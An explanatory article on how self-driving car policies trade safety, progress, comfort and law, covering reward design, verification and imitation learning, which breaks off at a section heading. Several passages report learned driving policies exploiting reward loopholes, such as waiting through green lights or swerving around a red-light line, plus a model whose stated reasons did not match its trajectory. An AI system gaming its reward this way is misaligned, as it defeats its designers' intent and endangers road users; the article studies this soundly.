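# Self-driving car control policies and the difficulty of listing every way they can go wrong

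## How a self-driving car decides what to do

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate through traffic with nobody driving it. Its automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that make this possible: sensors, computers, maps and a great deal of code, much of it neural networks. The driving policy, or control policy, is the part of the ADS that turns what the car has perceived into a planned path and speed. It determines when to go, when to yield, how much room to leave a cyclist, and whether to wait behind an obstacle or steer around it.

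Driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, had about 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Engineers grade driving automation in levels. Waymo's cars work at Level 4, which means nobody has to watch the road as long as the car stays inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and times its makers designed it for). At Level 2, a human driver must supervise throughout. Tesla sells car owners software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it classifies as Level 2 in *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators.

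An operational design domain can keep a car away from snow or fast roads. It is much less able to keep the car away from the odd situations that arise on ordinary streets in good weather, such as a double-parked delivery van, because these can happen almost anywhere.

### A van in the way

Suppose a self-driving car is on a street with one lane in each direction. A van has stopped ahead in the same lane with its hazard lights flashing, and another car is approaching from the far end. The self-driving car has to cross the centre line to get past the van.

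In its safety case framework, the robotaxi company Zoox (2026) divides the work among five software functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Localization compares sensor data with a map and outputs the car's position, heading and speed. The other four functions deal with the van.

The perception stage takes in camera images, radar detections and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In the open-source driving system Autoware, its output includes a list of objects, a grid of free and occupied space, and the state of any traffic lights. For the street above, the list would contain a stationary van with its outline, and a car 100 metres beyond it, approaching at 12.5 metres per second.

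Prediction takes those objects and puts out possible futures for each of them. Zoox's version looks about eight seconds ahead, starts afresh every tenth of a second and passes weighted predictions to the planner, as The Robot Report described it. Is the van about to move off? Earlier developers looked for hazard lights, and Popular Science's *Everything self-driving cars calculate before changing lanes* adds another cue: a vehicle that stands close to the curb and only partly in the lane may be there for a while. The people inside matter as well. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) mentions double-parked vehicles whose riders can hop out at any second. So the output might be an 85% chance that the van stays put with its doors shut, 10% that someone steps out into the gap, and 5% that it pulls away. (These figures are invented, like the distances.)

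Planning uses the predictions, the map, the route and the car's own motion to produce a trajectory. In Baidu's Apollo, another open-source system, a trajectory is a series of points along a path, each with a speed, an acceleration and a time (*Class Architecture and Overview*). The approaching car will reach the van in eight seconds and passing the van takes five, which leaves three seconds to spare if everyone behaves as expected. The planner must decide whether that is enough, given the 10% chance of a person in the gap and the certainty of a delay if the car waits. It does so by scoring the candidate trajectories against an objective, a formula for what counts as good driving.

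Control takes the chosen trajectory and puts out throttle, brake and steering commands. It does not reopen the question of whether to pass.

All this repeats many times a second, so the car carries out only the first moment of each plan before a newer plan replaces it. The planner therefore decides again and again whether to keep waiting behind the van. If one more second of waiting always scores slightly better than going, the car never leaves. Researchers who studied narrow streets in Pittsburgh said in CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges* that a driver who simply goes puts people at risk, while one who always pulls over for oncoming traffic may never make it down the street.

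### One network or several

In symbols, a policy π maps an observation *o* to a trajectory τ, so that τ = π(*o*). *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a concrete case. The observation consists of recent images from several cameras together with the car's own recent motion. The trajectory is

$$\tau = \{(x^i, y^i, \theta^i)\}_{i=1}^{64}$$

where each of the 64 waypoints has a position (*x*, *y*) and a heading θ. The waypoints come at ten per second, which makes a little over six seconds of driving.

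The definition does not specify what happens between *o* and τ. In a modular system such as Zoox's, engineers choose the intermediate outputs, so the policy itself starts from perception's list of objects and covers prediction and planning. In an end-to-end system, one neural network learns the whole mapping from sensor data to motion.

Tesla is the best-known current example. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, described a single large network that takes in pixels and other sensor data and produces the car's next action, with no explicit step for finding vehicles or road edges. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said the company had liked its older modular design because engineers could debug it, but gave it up largely because they could not write down what people want from a driver, down to how early to brake for an obstacle. In one example, which resembles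 the van problem, a car crosses to the oncoming side of a two-way road to avoid a puddle. Elluswamy argued that it is hard to write code that weighs the discomfort of the puddle against the risk of the oncoming lane, while anyone who looks at the scene can see that the road is clear and the car should go. That may well be true, but somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable to avoid discomfort. In an end-to-end system, people make that judgement through their choice of driving examples and training rewards, where it is harder to find.

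Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale at which it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

The technical gap is narrower than the argument makes it seem. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system in which one component quickly fuses sensor data into objects, a second reasons more slowly about the meaning of a scene (such as a burning vehicle ahead, beside a lane that is physically clear), and a decoder combines the two into predictions and trajectories. During training, error signals run back through the whole system, so in that sense it is end-to-end too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's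 self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports the same point from Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, who says that "end-to-end" refers to how a network is trained, not how many parts it has. Waymo's system still produces an explicit set of objects as an intermediate step, so an engineer can check whether the van is among them.

Waymo and Zoox also run a separate onboard check on each planned trajectory, which can intervene if the plan looks likely to cause a collision. This check doesn't help when a car is too cautious, because a plan to stay stopped behind a van, for example, involves no collision.

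### Asking a person

When the van has been there too long, or the scene is too confusing, the car can ask for remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the car. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do it. Waymo, replying to the same inquiry, wrote that its agents can suggest a path around an obstacle, and that its automated driving system resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for its whole fleet.

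Tesla's staff can do more than give advice. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The senator's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven declined to say, so outsiders cannot tell how often a policy handles difficult situations alone. A car that is able to reject advice can still follow bad advice. The senator's staff cite a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information.

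### Three ways to get the van wrong

The car may make a perception error, such as missing the van or placing it a metre from where it is. For example, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), lists a Zoox recall (a formal notice of a safety defect) for software that may not detect heavy smoke.

The car may detect the van correctly but make a prediction error, misjudging what the van's driver will do next. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), on an earlier Zoox recall, attributes a defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour.

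The car may also locate the van correctly, predict its driver's behavior sensibly, and still do the wrong thing. It may squeeze past when it should have waited, or wait ten minutes when any competent driver would have gone. This is a choice error. Better sensors do not fix it, because the fault is in how much risk the policy accepts in exchange for progress. How policies come to make such errors and how to find them beforehand are much less settled questions than how to detect a van.

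The driver-assistance company Mobileye explains why. Perception has a ground truth. People will agree on whether there is a car in front, so engineers can count the misses, and fewer misses always make a better car. But people may disagree about whether the car should have yielded at a junction, even if none of them is mistaken about any fact. More caution is not always an improvement either. On a residential road with parked cars along both sides, the safest policy would be to crawl in case a child shot out on an electric bike, but no human drives like that, and a car that did would block the street. Mobileye includes both prediction and choice in driving policy. Engineers can test predictions against what happens, at least over many cases (a single opened door does not refute a 10% estimate), but no later event can show that three seconds was the right margin to demand.

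Real behaviour is often hard to classify. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a Waymo car that spent about 30 seconds on the wrong side of a San Francisco street. Waymo defended this by saying that the car had recognised a risk to a fallen person in the right-hand lane and had carefully pulled out to pass. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a passenger who sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. That sounds like a choice error, in which the policy penalised entering the oncoming lane too heavily. It could equally be a prediction error, if the software kept expecting the parked car to drive away, and a passenger could not tell which it was.

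In a modular car, engineers could check the logged predictions to find out which kind of error occurred. With an end-to-end network they have less information, even when the network outputs an explanation. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out a reason alongside its trajectory. In one case the stated reason was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. When the researchers altered the image, the reason changed to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed roughly the same. Engineers cannot use a written reason of that sort to identify the kind of error.

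### The right system, or the system built right

Suppose engineers have a recording of a human driver who waited 40 seconds behind a van and then pulled out. In an open-loop test, they feed the recording to the policy and compare its planned path with the human's. If the policy would have pulled out after 20 seconds, the test registers a difference, but the oncoming traffic in the recording cannot respond to the earlier move. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. Elluswamy warns that open-loop results can look amazing but not carry over to actual driving. In a closed-loop test, usually in simulation, the car's actions change what happens next, so the oncoming driver can brake when the car pulls out.

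Someone must then judge whether making that driver brake was acceptable, which depends on the standard as well as the car. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish verification from validation, which they call "validity". Verification is the question "Did I build the system right?", meaning whether it meets its specification, and validation is the question "Did I build the right system?" They explain that a verification theorem establishes that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

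A system with such a proof can still fail if the assumption φ is false. For example, the proof may assume that oncoming drivers keep to the speed limit when one of them is driving at twice the limit. The system can also fail if ψ was the wrong requirement. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, which endlessly dumps its dirt out and cleans it up again.

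Suppose the specification ψ for passing the van lets the car cross the centre line only when it will have at least ten seconds to spare. Engineers could prove that the car obeys, but on a busy street it would wait behind the van all afternoon while other drivers went around both. If the margin were half a second, the proof might still succeed, but the car would frighten other road users. Both cars pass verification but fail validation, and the proof can't reveal the mistake because it takes the margin as given. Russell and colleagues say that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. They treat how an autonomous vehicle should trade a small probability of injury against a near-certain material cost as an ethical question, and ask whether national standards should answer it. Mobileye also wants regulators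 to define reasonable risk.

With a learned policy, engineers may never have specified how many seconds of margin the car needs before it pulls out around a van. Tesla told European regulators that its trajectories come from a "continuous probabilistic optimization" that does not fit deterministic, rules-based regulation. Engineers can still test whether such a car keeps to a stated limit, but they cannot look up the margin it requires.

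## How a driving objective weighs safety, progress, comfort and law

The objective that a planner uses to score its candidate trajectories is usually a weighted sum of costs:

$$J(\tau) = w_s\,c_{\text{safety}}(\tau) + w_p\,c_{\text{progress}}(\tau) + w_c\,c_{\text{comfort}}(\tau) + w_l\,c_{\text{law}}(\tau)$$

Each *c* measures how badly the trajectory τ does on one criterion, and each weight *w* sets how much that criterion matters. The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves through trial and error, researchers usually reverse the sign and maximize a reward.

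The safety penalty can be the predicted probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. Many objectives also penalize near misses, such as a short time-to-collision (the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction). The progress penalty is based on delay or distance not covered. The comfort penalty rises with hard braking, sharp steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The law penalty covers offences such as crossing a red light or speeding.

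Individual costs can be quite simple. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a planner for a junction where cars merge from both sides. If the car should give way to another vehicle, the cost is

$$\max(0,\; t_{\text{other}} - t_{\text{car}} + 0.5)$$

where the two times are when each vehicle reaches the point at which their paths cross. The cost is zero if the car arrives at least half a second after the other vehicle, and it grows the earlier the car arrives.

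The costs come in different units, such as probabilities, seconds and traffic offences, and the weights convert them into a single one. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, publish a full set of numbers. They trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, which means that copies of the same policy drove all the moving vehicles in a simulator and learned from meeting one another. They varied the weights from car to car during training and set them to their maximum for testing. The main terms at those settings were:

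| Good | Event | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Reaching the next waypoint, about five seconds further on | +0.25 |
| Safety | Hitting a vehicle or the road edge at *v* metres per second | −(1 + 0.1*v*) |
| Law | Crossing the stop line of a red light | −1 |
| Comfort | Each tenth of a second with acceleration above 3 m/s² | −0.01 |

A collision at 10 metres per second deducts 2 points, as much as the car earns for reaching eight waypoints, or 40 seconds of progress. Crossing a red light deducts the equivalent of 20 seconds of progress. A crash also ends the car's run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, but the penalty is still surprisingly small. The researchers surely don't believe that a crash is about as bad as being 40 seconds late. They took most of the terms from an earlier system, Gigaflow, and wanted a reward that a policy could learn from.

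### Sixty seconds behind the van

An invented example shows how much depends on such an exchange rate. A car behind the van can wait 60 seconds for a clear road, or pass now with a probability *p* of a collision. Let *C* be the cost of a collision and *w* the cost of one second's delay. Passing costs *pC* on average and waiting costs 60*w*, so the car passes when

$$pC < 60w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{60}{C/w}$$

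Only the ratio *C*/*w* matters. It is the number of seconds of delay that the objective treats as equal to one collision.

Suppose engineers set the ratio to 10,000, which makes a collision as bad as a delay of nearly three hours. The car will then pass whenever the risk of a collision is below 0.6%. A fleet that met a thousand such vans a day, at a risk just under that threshold, would have about six collisions a day from this manoeuvre alone.

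The engineers decide that the car should wait if the risk is as high as one in a million, which requires *C*/*w* to exceed 60 million seconds, or nearly two years. After the change, on a quiet street, the car's software estimates a one in 100,000 chance that a shape behind a hedge is a child about to run out. The shape is a dustbin, but that estimate makes the car wait up to 600 seconds (ten minutes) under the new ratio.

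The formula is consistent, since a risk ten times as large justifies a wait ten times as long. But the engineers compared only one pair of outcomes, a minute's delay and a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and the weight they chose fixed the car's behaviour in every other situation where delay and risk conflict, including the one with the hedge, which nobody had considered. A high ratio also makes the car's behaviour depend on very small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Engineers would need an enormous number of similar scenes to find out whether an estimate of one in 100,000 should have been one in ten million.

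### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined the rewards that researchers use. They gathered all 13 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at top-tier robotics or machine learning venues, and added six from respected venues closer to the car industry. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study, wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers, and then applied eight "sanity checks".

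| Check | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a style of driving, on top of points for outcomes | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference orderings | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | Acceptance of more risk than people accept | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
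| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns a good score | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about but the formula omits | All 10 rewards, by the reviewers' own judgement |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained policy looked right | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
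| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat failure on the other three as a warning.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. One of the rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. It gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts two points for leaving the lane, but only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. They calculated that on a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes halfway scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

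The indifference check adds a trip that succeeds. If *G* is the total score of a trip, there is some probability of success *q* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G(\text{parked}) = q\,G(\text{success}) + (1-q)\,G(\text{crash})$$

A reward for crossing a junction might give +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. A car that stays parked until the 20-second limit scores −1. A successful crossing takes four seconds and scores 0.8, and a car that crashes halfway scores −10.1. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 83.5% of crossings succeed, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Because the crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores better on average than staying parked as long as the car covers more than 0.11 km per collision.

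The strictest of the nine rewards required about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

One argument for small crash penalties is that a policy crashes constantly at the start of training, so with a realistic penalty it would soon learn not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a researcher could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward would reflect the risk people accept.

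Newer rewards still fail these checks. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road. If a parked car scores zero, a car that crashes once for every success scores no worse than one that stays parked. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 100 points for completing a route and subtracts 1 for a collision, which also ends the trip. On those figures, a car that crashes halfway finishes with 49 points, while a parked car gets none.

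A driving objective can also penalize delay without listing a penalty for it. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies future rewards once per time step. Jaeger and colleagues leave out a separate penalty for delay because the discount already creates urgency. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* uses a factor of 0.99 for each tenth of a second, so a goal reached five seconds later is worth only 0.61 of a point, although the table of rewards has no entry for the delay. If the goal lay just past the van, passing at once with a collision risk of *p* would have an expected score of 1 − 2*p*, which is better than waiting five seconds whenever *p* is below about 20%.

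These calculations do not predict how often the trained cars crash. The trained policy also learns from recorded human driving, and in most scenes a car can avoid a collision while giving up almost nothing, so even a small penalty is enough. Sisask and colleagues found that simulated cars with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no difference. The accepted level of risk becomes visible when caution means giving up a lot, as it does behind the van, and such scenes may be too rare to affect an average.

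Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which removes the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an invented figure), one death equals about two billion seconds of delay, and the car should wait a minute to avoid a one in 35 million chance of killing someone. To avoid a scrape that costs $5,000 to repair, it should wait a minute only if the risk is above one in 15,000. Engineers who use this method therefore have to distinguish between kinds of collision instead of giving them all the same cost *C*. The method doesn't fix the dustbin problem, because the car would still multiply a large cost by a false probability.

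The terms can be as hard to define as their weights. Measuring progress as the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. Comfort also includes things that acceleration does not measure, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes safely but later than the passenger would have.

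### Shaping and loopholes

A policy that gets points only on arrival may drive at random for a very long time before it earns any. Designers therefore add points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. The rewards in Knox and colleagues' survey include penalties for straying from the lane centre, changing lanes, and not steering straight. These penalties make sense most of the time, but a penalty for leaving the lane centre also penalises the car for giving a cyclist more room, and a penalty for changing lanes discourages it from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably at the kerb.

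*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses a reward that adds points for distance along the lane, points for speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final bonus or penalty. The speed points are proportional to *v*/80, with *v* in kilometres per hour, so a car doing 40 gets half as many per time step as a car doing 80, even on a street where 40 is the right speed. The distance and speed terms also reward largely the same thing, since distance per time step is speed multiplied by time.

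Some kinds of shaping are provably safe. A designer can define a potential Φ for each state of the car, such as its closeness to the destination, and add

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the car moves from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. The car gains points as it gets closer and loses them as it moves away, so driving in circles earns nothing extra, and the best policy is the same with or without the added points. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight discussed a guarantee of this sort.

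Without one, a policy may find a loophole, a behaviour that earns a high score but defeats the purpose of the reward. Jaeger and colleagues describe an example from Roach, an earlier policy for the CARLA simulator. Its reward gives points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red, when standing still would again earn full points. In most training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

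Sisask and colleagues' policy learned to run red lights. In their simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car gets a penalty for crossing it, but the oncoming lane has no line. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and continued through the junction. Most of the others happened because the training simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

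Their policy also did not follow rules that the reward left out. The researchers did not reward yielding at a stop line, partly because they had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, which would be dangerous among human drivers who expect other cars to follow the rule.

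The easiest way for a car to exploit a flawed reward is to stand still. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a reward that penalizes collisions but gives no points for progress tends to produce a car that stays where it is. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions rewards that add a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car can keep earning.

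People exploit loopholes too. The CARLA project runs a public competition in which a driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction factor. The factor used to start at 1 and shrink by a fixed proportion with each infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this could make it worthwhile to stop early. Suppose that each infraction multiplies the factor by 0.6 and a car commits one in every tenth of the route. It scores 7.2 out of 100 if it stops after a fifth of the route, and 0.6 if it finishes. CARLA said that entrants were indeed looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is

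$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where *n* is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c* reflects how serious that type is. With *c* set so that the first infraction again cuts the factor to 0.6, the same car scores 8.6 if it stops after a fifth of the route and 13 if it finishes, so stopping no longer helps. The new formula has a side effect of its own. The first infraction cuts the factor by 40%, but the eleventh cuts it by only about 8%, so a car that has already driven badly loses little by driving worse.

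Jaeger and colleagues tried to design a reward without loopholes. They multiplied each step's progress along the route by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for things like speeding, instead of summing separate terms, and a serious infraction ended the trip. The total reward is finite, so a car cannot earn points indefinitely by waiting at a light. Their policy's driving score on a CARLA benchmark was 64, against 22 for Roach, though a planner with hand-written rules and extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. The advantage over Roach came partly from scale. When the researchers trained a policy on Roach's summed reward with four times as much data per update, its score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not move, because it could still earn points for position and heading by standing still in the middle of the lane.

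### Getting the weights from people

If engineers cannot say what a second of delay is worth, they might infer it from how people drive. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights under which recorded driving choices score well. Another method asks people to rate trajectories or choose between pairs of them, and fits a reward that reproduces their answers. The reward can be a neural network, so nobody has to list its terms. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that such reward models suit qualities that are hard to write as fixed rules.

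Very different weights can explain the same choices. In the van example, a driver might wait 60 seconds when the risk of passing was 1% and pass at once when it was one in 10,000. The first choice implies that *C*/*w* is above 6,000, and the second that it is below 600,000. Every value in between is consistent with both choices. But if the risk were one in 1,000, a car using the lowest of those values would wait at most six seconds to avoid it, while a car using the highest would wait up to ten minutes.

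More recordings narrow the range of possible weights only if they include difficult trade-offs. Careful drivers rarely have to choose between a real risk and a long delay, so ordinary driving provides the least evidence about the most important weight. For example, Sisask and colleagues' cars behaved alike with penalty coefficients of 0.3 and 1, so an observer could not tell them apart by how often they hit the road edge. (Multiplying every weight by the same number also leaves all choices unchanged, but that ambiguity is harmless.) Human drivers also make mistakes and break speed limits, and a method that assumes their choices were right will treat the mistakes as preferences.

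Asking people to compare chosen pairs of trajectories can fill some of the gaps, because researchers can construct dilemmas that drivers seldom meet. The resulting reward can still have loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an existing score that compares a policy's trajectory with up to three trajectories that people have rated. The score uses only the car's positions after three and five seconds, so the car could drift anywhere in between without affecting it. It also uses only the best match among the rated trajectories, so a policy could score well by copying whichever is easiest. The researchers instead checked the position every second and averaged over the ratings with weights that the policy could not influence.

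A reward can also combine hand-written rules with a learned model. In *DriveReward* (2026), adding scores from a learned model to a rule-based reward made driving safer and slightly less efficient. A car that simply maximises its reward may be unpredictable to people, so *SPACeR* (2025) adds a signal from a model of human driving that scores how human-like the car's behaviour is. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares rewards that experts wrote with rewards that language models designed, and with scores from models that measure how well a camera image matches a description.

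It is hard to tell whether any of these rewards is right. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one. Their checks still help, since anyone can use a learned reward to score a parked car, a crash and a successful trip, then compare the results. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and called it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour somewhere in a domain as complex as driving. A newer idea is to examine the trained network. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) trained the same network on the same data with three different rewards, and found that attention to the planned route differed by a factor of two. Measuring attention can reveal that a car hardly uses its route, but it does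 not measure how much risk the car will accept to save a minute.

### Limits around the objective

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016, on statistical grounds, that safety should not depend on the objective's weights at all. Suppose a policy for overtaking scores between −1 and 1 on each attempt without an accident, and −*r* when there is an accident, which happens with probability *p*. Accidents then lower the average score by *pr*. If *pr* is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one, so *r* has to be much larger than 1/*p*. For an accident rate of one in a billion, the penalty must be far more than a billion points.

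Such a penalty makes learning nearly impossible. The variance of the score is about *pr*², which is larger than *r*. A learner would see an accident only about once in a billion attempts, so almost every batch of training data would contain none, and the rare batch that contained one would outweigh all the others.

The researchers split the policy into two parts. A learned part chooses what they call desires, such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which vehicles to let go first. A planner that is not learned turns these desires into a weighted cost and finds the trajectory that minimizes it while satisfying hard constraints. For instance, the car may not leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time. A bad weight might then make the car merge clumsily, but the planner would reject any trajectory that broke a constraint. The researchers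 tried this on simulated merges with proprietary software, and called the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

The argument works for collisions, and a hard limit has an advantage over a weight because no delay, however long, can justify exceeding it. But someone still has to choose the limit. Every trajectory past the van carries some risk, so a limit of zero would keep the car there forever. If the engineers choose one in a million and the software estimates a one in 100,000 chance of a child behind the hedge, the car will not go until the estimate changes, whereas the weighted car from the earlier example waits ten minutes and then goes.

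*RefineDrive* (2026) builds a similar priority into training. A trajectory gets points for progress only if it avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area and keeps a sufficient time-to-collision. An unsafe trajectory can therefore never outscore a safe one, which deals with the worst failures that Knox and colleagues found. Among the trajectories that pass, the reward is still a weighted sum of progress and safety margin, and this trade-off determines how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

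Engineers can also rank rules so that a car never breaks a more important rule to satisfy a less important one. Both constraints and rankings cover only what their designers thought to include. Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. A car can do that without hitting anything, leaving the road or coming within seconds of a collision, so rules against those outcomes would not always prevent it.

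## How learning from data adds mistakes that nobody wrote down

A driving policy can also contain tradeoffs that appear in no formula, because it learned them from recordings of people driving. In imitation learning, engineers collect a very large number of moments from human driving, each recording what the car's sensors or perception software registered and what the driver did next. A neural network predicts the driver's action from the sensor or perception data, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to bring the prediction a little closer to what the driver did. Engineers also call these parameters weights, but they are different from the weights of a driving objective. After enough rounds, the network outputs roughly what a human would have done, even in many scenes that no recording contains. The simplest form of imitation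 learning, behaviour cloning, treats every moment as a separate prediction.

Nobody specifies how a network trained on recorded driving should weigh delay against the risk of a collision. If the recorded drivers usually pulled out around a stopped van with four seconds to spare, the network will tend to leave about four seconds. If they were couriers running late, it might leave two. Choosing which recordings to keep also affects what the network learns. For *ChauffeurNet*, a Waymo project, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time. This is a sensible way to avoid training on hours of a stationary car, but it could also remove many of the drivers who waited patiently behind a van, so the network would learn mostly from the impatient ones.

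### Small errors that grow

A cloned policy learns from situations that human drivers got into, but it has to handle the ones its own outputs lead to. Suppose it drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb. Human drivers rarely do this, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The policy's next output is therefore likely to be a bit worse, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

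Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action at a typical step of the expert's own driving. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The expected total cost *J* of the learned policy π, compared with the expert's policy π\*, then obeys

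$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance of at least one mistake during the drive is at most *T*ε. In the worst case, the car never returns to situations like those in its training data, so a single mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most *T*²ε.

Suppose the policy makes a decision ten times a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Ten seconds of driving is 100 steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the car would average 0.01 bad steps in that time, but the bound allows 1. Over a minute, or 600 steps, the average would be 0.06 and the bound would be 36, because the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

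Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems are this bad, and propose a remedy called DAgger. The half-trained policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. If an expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the extra error grows only in proportion to *T*. The drawback is that a half-trained car has to get into trouble, either on the road or in simulation.

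*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that plain behaviour cloning can also keep error growth proportional to *T*, if it measures error with the logarithmic loss, the same policy applies at every step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers don't, and when an expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can return. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A wide enough spread in the expert's data can prevent this, but careful drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so recordings of them lack much of that spread.

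### Copying the wrong cause

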